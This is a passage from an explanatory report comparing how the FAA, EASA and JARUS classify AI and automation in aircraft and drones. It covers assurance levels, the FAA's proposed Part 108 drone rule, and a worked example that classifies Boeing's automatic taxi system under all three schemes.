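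The FAA and EASA differ more on where to start. The FAA suggests beginning with AI functions whose failure would have only minor effects, then moving to more critical ones as it gains experience. EASA's initial limit allows AI items up to assurance level C, which normally corresponds to major effects. The FAA's suggestion is not a fixed limit, and the agency also adjusts its standards to the risk that society accepts. It says level D may be enough for a system that could cause loss of control on a small drone, although the same failure on an airliner would normally call for level A.

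It is difficult to draw a boundary around "AI", even for the FAA's own example of AI already in use. The FAA's roadmap describes ACAS X, the newer collision avoidance family, as using risk models "developed through machine learning". Under EASA's approach, the ACAS X table would have no AI level, because a computer calculates it from a model that engineers wrote. The FAA's categories do not depend on whether ACAS X counts as AI, since following an advisory is the same task either way.

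The roadmap is partly out of date. It refers to President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The FAA planned to update it periodically. In the meantime, the agency handles individual AI projects through issue papers, which set out how a particular design can meet the rules. American manufacturers, like European ones, are still waiting for the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard on machine learning.

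### The FAA's objection to AI teammates

In its roadmap, the FAA tells designers not to describe AI as a person. Its automation framework extends this advice to all automation and lists "teaming" and "assistant" as words to avoid. EASA uses both ideas in the names of its levels, calling Level 1B "human assistance" and Level 2 "human-AI teaming".

The FAA's main concern is that calling software a co-pilot suggests it can take some of the blame, when the responsibility belongs to the people who designed or operate it. The FAA also worries that pilots will expect the software to fail as a person would. A tired co-pilot may slow down or sound uncertain before making a mistake, but a neural network may give a wrong answer instantly and with high confidence.

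The FAA would reject much of the language that EASA uses for Proxima, its hypothetical virtual co-pilot. EASA wants a Level 2B system to respond to a pilot's counterarguments. The FAA says that AI can perform autopilot functions but cannot be a co-pilot, and that a system containing AI is not another human with whom pilots "can reason or negotiate".

The FAA is right about responsibility, and EASA largely agrees, since it keeps the pilot accountable at Level 2. But even if the FAA avoids the word "teaming", the manufacturer of a system that talks to the pilot and takes over the radio when the pilot is busy still has to decide how the system will announce the change and how the pilot can refuse it. EASA has objectives for this. The FAA could ask for the same features in plainer language, such as "the system must announce a transfer of the radio".

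European air traffic management has also adopted the language of teaming. SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap*, which plans the automation of air traffic control up to 2045, describes humans as "system components" that share responsibility for safety with automation. The FAA's objection applies especially here, because a component cannot be accountable for anything, even if that component is a human controller.

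### How JARUS evaluates a function

JARUS, the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems, is a group of national aviation authorities that drafts recommendations for uncrewed aircraft. Countries can choose whether to adopt them. *JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations* (Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for assessing the automation in a proposed drone operation and its effect on safety. It also covers the roles of the manufacturer, operator, pilot, service providers and regulator at each level of automation.

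JARUS has six levels. EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation* explains them using the control of a drone's airspeed:

| Level | Name | How the drone's airspeed is controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual operation | The pilot moves the throttle without an airspeed reading |
| 1 | Assisted operation | The pilot moves the throttle using a display of the airspeed and its limits |
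| 2 | Task reduction | The pilot chooses an airspeed and the machine adjusts the throttle |
| 3 | Supervised automation | The machine chooses the airspeed while the pilot supervises |
| 4 | Manage by exception | The machine chooses the airspeed and alerts the pilot if it breaches a limit |
| 5 | Full automation | The machine controls the airspeed, and no pilot is expected to monitor it or intervene |

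An evaluator applies these levels to a function within its operational design domain. A drone that follows a person, for example, may detect the person, control its flight and avoid obstacles at three different levels, and the whole "follow-me" function may be at a fourth. EASA would instead give a learned system the highest level that any of its functions reached.

JARUS has become wary of its own automation levels. In the *Whitepaper on the Automation of the Airspace Environment* (2024), its automation group argues that people automate functions rather than systems, and that levels can oversimplify a complete aircraft. The group hopes its method will lead people to analyse functions instead of relying on levels. It also doubts that every function will become fully autonomous, citing responsibility for the safety of an operation as one that may not.

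The white paper groups the levels to help organise airspace. Levels 0 to 2 are "legacy", levels 3 and 4 are "machine-aided", and level 5 is "automated". The groups apply to functions such as staying clear of other aircraft and communicating a planned path. They work well when all of an aircraft's functions are at similar levels. But a drone might avoid other aircraft automatically at level 4 while its pilot reports its path by voice at level 0, and the definitions do not assign that drone to any group.

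JARUS also considers where the drone will fly. It divides operations into categories A, B and C, in order of increasing risk. An unproven obstacle detector might be acceptable over empty farmland, where a crash would probably hurt nobody. Over a city, the same drone could operate at the same automation level but would need a more mature detector or a design that stayed safe if the detector failed.

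For functions that can request a human takeover, JARUS suggests counting the requests per hour, with fewer requests indicating a more resilient system. If one supervisor watched 20 drones and each made a request every 50 hours, the supervisor would get about one request every two and a half hours. The request rate is useful for planning staff, but it is an incomplete measure of safety. A drone that misidentified an obstacle with high confidence would make no request, so it might seem more resilient than one that detected its uncertainty and requested help.

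### Part 108 and the drone operator

The FAA's proposed Part 108 would create standard rules for flying drones beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). The agency published the proposal in August 2025, three years after an advisory committee delivered its *UAS BVLOS ARC Final Report* (2022). Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December 2026 that the final rule was still under White House review, which had begun in July. The statutory deadline was 7 December.

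The proposal would make the operator, usually a company, responsible for much of what the law now expects of an individual pilot. The operator would appoint an operations supervisor with overall responsibility, and flight coordinators to oversee the flights and intervene if needed. Neither role would require a pilot certificate. The drones would be highly automated, so a coordinator would mainly give simple commands instead of steering.

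This arrangement suits a delivery company better than the traditional rule, because the company decides how many drones each person watches, when the drones fly and how to maintain them. A rule that made only the coordinator responsible for a missed alert would give the company little reason to hire more staff.

Holding the operator responsible could be used to avoid asking what any person can do during a flight. A company can pay compensation after a crash, but only its employees or software can notice an alert. The FAA would still need to check that a coordinator had time to respond, as it would for a supervised task in an airliner.

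Under the FAA's automation categories, flying a Part 108 drone is an autonomous task if the coordinator cannot steer it, even though the coordinator can order it to land. The category would help determine how reliable the flight controls must be, while Part 108 would govern the company and its staff. Neither an EASA-style level nor a JARUS number would by itself determine who is responsible.

Others in industry had already raised this question. In *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper from ASTM's autonomy committee, Blanks, Cook and colleagues treat the pilot's command authority as an issue that has to be addressed as flight becomes more autonomous. The contributors include a NASA researcher and people from the drone company Wing and the air taxi company Wisk, both of which would benefit from rules that require fewer pilots.

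In *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Badgi (2026) expects routine long-distance drone flights to help with emergency response, inspections and deliveries. She argues that American leadership in this field depends on getting the safety arrangements right. Under Part 108, those arrangements include the company's staffing and procedures as well as the drone's software.

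### One taxi system under three schemes

Boeing's automatic taxi system shows how the three schemes differ. It processes the controller's spoken clearance, reads it back, proposes a route and taxis the aircraft along it while the pilots watch. EASA itself assigned the whole system the level 2A shown in the table below. The other entries come from applying each body's definitions to Boeing's design, although JARUS wrote its method for drones.

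| Task | EASA | FAA | JARUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a route, which the crew confirms | 1B | Assistive | 2 |
| Read the clearance back to the controller | 2B, if partial authority is enough | Supervised | 3 |
| Drive along the route and avoid obstacles | 2A | Supervised | 3 |
| The whole system | 2A as published; 2B if the highest level counts | No overall category | Probably 3 for taxiing as a whole |

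The readback complicates classification only under EASA's scheme, because EASA has to give the whole system one level. A small task with less supervision can therefore raise the level of everything else. The FAA puts the readback and the driving in the same category because pilots have to monitor the automation in both tasks and can correct its mistakes.

The FAA accepts that an applicant may need to divide a high-level task, such as navigating, into smaller ones, but its framework has no rule about when to stop dividing. The FAA would need something like EASA's rule against slicing to keep applicants from choosing tasks that produce convenient categories.

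However, classifying small tasks separately can reveal dangers that a high-level description hides. On the 737 MAX, MCAS moved the stabiliser while the pilot flew by hand. If Boeing had classified "trim the stabiliser" as supervised, the FAA's definition would have required pilots to recognise unwanted trim and be able to mitigate it or take over. Boeing could still have made the same optimistic assumptions about pilots, but they would have been harder to overlook.

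The word "supervised" adds to the confusion. The FAA would use it for the taxi system's driving, and JARUS also calls its level 3 "supervised automation". EASA calls the same oversight "directed" and uses "supervised" for Level 2B, where the system has more independence. An American engineer who described the taxi system to EASA as supervised could suggest the wrong level.

The schemes also differ on whether the classification can change during operation. Suppose heavy rain makes the lidar unusable and the pilots have to taxi by hand. The system stays at EASA's Level 2A because the level describes its highest capability. The FAA's category also still describes the automation, even though it is now switched off. Under JARUS's method, the function has left its operational design domain, so taxiing drops to level 0 or 1.

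Accident investigators benefit from a level that can change, while a fixed level is more useful to developers, but the two kinds can be used together. For example, SESAR JU uses automation levels for air traffic control that can fall when a situation becomes too complex, and it matches each one to an EASA AI level for cases where AI provides the automation.

If Boeing improved the system enough that the pilots could read charts while it taxied and respond only to alerts, the taxiing function would move to EASA's Level 3A, the FAA's alternative category and JARUS's level 4. All three changes would reflect the same loss of supervision. If Boeing then replaced every learned part with conventional software that behaved identically, the system would lose its EASA level but keep its FAA category and JARUS level.

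The classifications also have different consequences. EASA's level helps determine which of its listed objectives apply. The FAA calls its category a "significant factor" in setting requirements for reliability and pilot qualifications, but has published no matching list. JARUS uses its level in a safety assessment that also considers the risk of the operation, and a national authority decides what to require. If Boeing moved the driving from the FAA's supervised category to its alternative category, it would therefore start a discussion with the FAA about reliability and pilot qualifications. Moving from Level 2A to 3A would put the system in a level that EASA's finished guidance does not cover.

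A manufacturer seeking approval in both Europe and the United States could avoid some duplicated work by starting with a list of tasks. For each task, it could record what the machine does, whether a person must monitor it, whether that person can take over, and which parts use machine learning. It could then work out all three classifications from the list and the operating conditions. "Level 2A" alone would not be enough to reconstruct the list, because it does not show which tasks the pilots can still do themselves.
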